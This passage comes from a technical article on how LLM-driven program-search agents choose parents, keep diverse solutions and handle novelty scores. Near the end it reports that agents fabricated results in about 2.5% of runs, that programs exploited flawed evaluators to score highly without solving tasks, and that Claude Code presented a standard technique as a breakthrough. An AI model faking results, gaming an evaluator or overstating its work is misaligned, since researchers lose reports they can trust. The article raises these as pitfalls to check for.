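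The equation is always true, but it doesn't prove that false claims caused the stagnation. Lu and colleagues describe their experiments only as consistent with this explanation. To test for the problem, a developer can compare the search with the same number of direct answers from the model. If the direct answers are better, the history is hurting the search, and clearing it is the easiest remedy to try. If both are poor, and removing expert advice from the prompt makes the direct answers much worse, the model probably lacks knowledge that clearing the history can't supply.

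For this second case, Lu and colleagues propose Population-Curated Policy Optimization (PCPO), which trains the model on the good programs it has already found. PCPO keeps these programs in an archive and removes any that differ only in comments or layout. It accepts a close variant of a stored program only if the variant scores better by a set margin. Training alternates between new programs, which keep the model exploring, and the best and most varied programs in the archive.

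The reasoning behind PCPO is that training on one program also makes similar programs more likely. Suppose training raises the log-probability of program A by at least ε, and the log-probabilities of A and a similar program B never differ by more than δ, either before or after training. Then:

increase in log-probability of B ≥ ε − 2δ

With ε = 1.0 and δ = 0.3, the increase is at least 0.4, so B becomes at least 1.49 times as likely. If B is better than A, the model can move towards the best program in small steps. But the result applies to every program near A, including worse ones, and the same training could make A harder to leave if A is a local optimum. Lu and colleagues say their argument does not guarantee that a chain of improvements exists or that PCPO will find it.

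After training on four chip designs, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on average across 16 designs. It beat GPT-5.5 on the four training designs but did slightly worse on the other 12. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the varied archive contributed. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which rules it out for most commercial models.

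### How choosing high scorers removes variety

An agent that favors high-scoring programs when choosing parents loses methods even when the model proposes many. Suppose an agent has ten programs that use ten different methods. It draws ten parents, possibly picking the same one several times, and replaces the old programs with their offspring. If every program has the same chance at each draw, about 6.5 methods survive the round on average. If the best program gets half the probability and the others share the rest equally, about 4.9 survive. If the agent always picks the best program, only one method survives. A lost method returns only if the model proposes it again.

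Islands and MAP-Elites archives slow this loss by limiting which programs compete. A simpler option is to reduce a program's chance of selection as its number of children grows, for example with this weight:

weight = score weight / (1 + number of children)

Suppose a tuned grid has a score weight of 0.9 and already has 17 children, while a new optimizer has a score weight of 0.5 and one child. Their selection weights are 0.05 and 0.25, so the agent is five times as likely to work on the optimizer. If the optimizer's children score badly, its advantage shrinks as it gains more of them.

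*ShinkaEvolve* compares three ways of choosing parents on the circle-packing task. The simplest always changes the starting program and ignores all results. Hill climbing always changes the best program so far. Weighted sampling favours good programs but sometimes picks others. Hill climbing improved quickly but soon reached a plateau, while weighted sampling kept improving and finished ahead of the other two.

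In a second test on the same task, novelty rejection, which discards near-copies, led to much better results than accepting every proposal. The similarity threshold was 0.95. Because the check happens before the evaluator runs, it saves evaluations, as the memory in DAPS does.

A similarity threshold of 0.95 can also reject the wrong programs. In Zhang and Lu's comparison, the average similarity under one embedding model was above 0.95 for programs that look alike but take different steps, and below 0.95 for rewrites of a single algorithm. A filter based on that model would tend to discard new methods and keep rewrites, although having a language model check the close matches can recover some of the new methods.

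Both tests used a single task, circle packing, and its default prompt contains strong hints about good methods. Gideoni and colleagues found that simple sampling often matched ShinkaEvolve on other mathematical problems. The tests are good evidence that weighted sampling and novelty rejection help ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, but they don't show that these methods help in general.

### Selection rules that change during a run

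AdaEvolve and EvoX adjust their selection during a run. AdaEvolve explores more within a group of programs when that group's recent gains are small, and EvoX revises the search strategy itself. The evidence for these rules is mixed. In the kernel experiment by Zhang and colleagues, EvoX did only about as well as CORAL, which leaves such decisions to its agents.

AgentDiscover lets the agent choose or replace the selection rule. Its database records each candidate's lineage and the idea behind it, so the agent can apply a classic rule with one query. For example, it can imitate MAP-Elites by requesting the best candidate for each idea. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a stronger model can then improve the search as well as the programs. But a model that tends to search narrowly may also choose a narrow rule, so developers should log which queries the agent uses.

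Comparing the variety of all proposals with the variety of the programs that became parents can show whether the selection rule is causing the narrowing. If the effective number of families is 4.0 among the proposals and 1.3 among the parents, the rule is removing methods that the model proposes. The next step is to repeat the run, changing only the rule. SkyDiscover, a software framework from UC Berkeley, makes this easier because it separates selection from prompt building, program generation and evaluation.

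### Six search strategies in Heuresis

*Heuresis* (2026) is the broadest comparison of selection rules for research agents so far. It tests six strategies:

- a greedy search, as the baseline
- MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each type
- Go-Explore, which returns to stored candidates and explores from there
- Islands, an evolutionary search with separate groups
- Curiosity and Omni, two strategies designed to move away from earlier ideas.

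The agents worked on pretraining language models, reinforcement learning, and unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. The study covers 3,222 scored runs. It rates quality, diversity and novelty separately, because a strategy can do well on one and poorly on another. For example, ten versions of one new method are novel but not diverse.

The choice of strategy affected where ideas fell on the three scales, so a developer can use it to get more varied or more unusual proposals. But no strategy produced ideas that were both newer and better than those of the others. No idea was rated "original", and only a few had as little as minor similarity to earlier work. Those few never came close to the best results of known recipes, and only one of them, across all strategies and domains, ranked among the top ten for quality.

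This is strong evidence that changing the selection rule is not enough to produce original and successful research. The new ideas weren't necessarily bad, because people have refined the known methods for years and a new one often needs several rounds of tuning before it can compete. We also can't tell much from this result about whether variety among known methods is useful, which matters more to a developer who only wants a better score.

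*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about originality. The researchers took the best of three solutions for each combination of model and task, 252 in all, and reviewed by hand every one that seemed to use a novel approach. They confirmed only three as novel. All three used familiar components but applied a new insight about the particular task. A system that rewards unfamiliar components could therefore miss this kind of novelty.

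### Why novelty should not be part of the score

Adding a novelty bonus to the task score can make a worse program win. In the circle task, suppose the bonus is 0.1 times a novelty rating between 0 and 1. A tuned program with a sum of radii of 2.63 and a novelty of 0.05 gets 2.635. A strange program with a sum of 2.56 and a novelty of 0.90 gets 2.65 and wins, although its sum is barely better than the simple grid's. A smaller bonus avoids this mistake, but the right size depends on the task and changes as the gains get smaller.

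Novelty was also weakly linked to success in the Kaggle study by Bhushan and colleagues. AIDE with GPT-5 produced solutions that were more unusual than gold-medal ones, but they usually didn't reach medal level.

The novelty rating is easy to inflate. The poet prompt nearly tripled one embedding measure without a clear increase in the number of ideas, so a bonus based on embeddings could reward unusual wording. Asking the agent to rate novelty is no safer. *Automating ML for Science* reports that Claude Code repeatedly presented cosine learning-rate schedules, which have been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough.

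Faked results are another problem. *Heuresis* reports 40 confirmed fabrications in 1,628 scored runs, about 2.5%, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work allowed programs to earn high scores without solving the task. A program that exploits a flawed evaluator may look new and excellent, so someone should read the most unusual high-scoring programs before the agent builds on them.

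It is safer to use novelty to choose which ideas to test and the task score to choose the winning program. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests several such rules as hypotheses from a single run. Most attempts would build on the current best program, but every k-th attempt would have to introduce a mechanism the agent has not tried, even if it seems unlikely to succeed. The agent could also keep a few leading programs with different designs and divide its attempts among them.

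With k = 5, an agent with 100 tests would reserve 20 for new mechanisms. If each mechanism gets one test for its first version and three for repairs and tuning, the agent can try five of them. A developer can then compare the best of the five with what the agent would have gained by using those 20 tests to refine the leading program.
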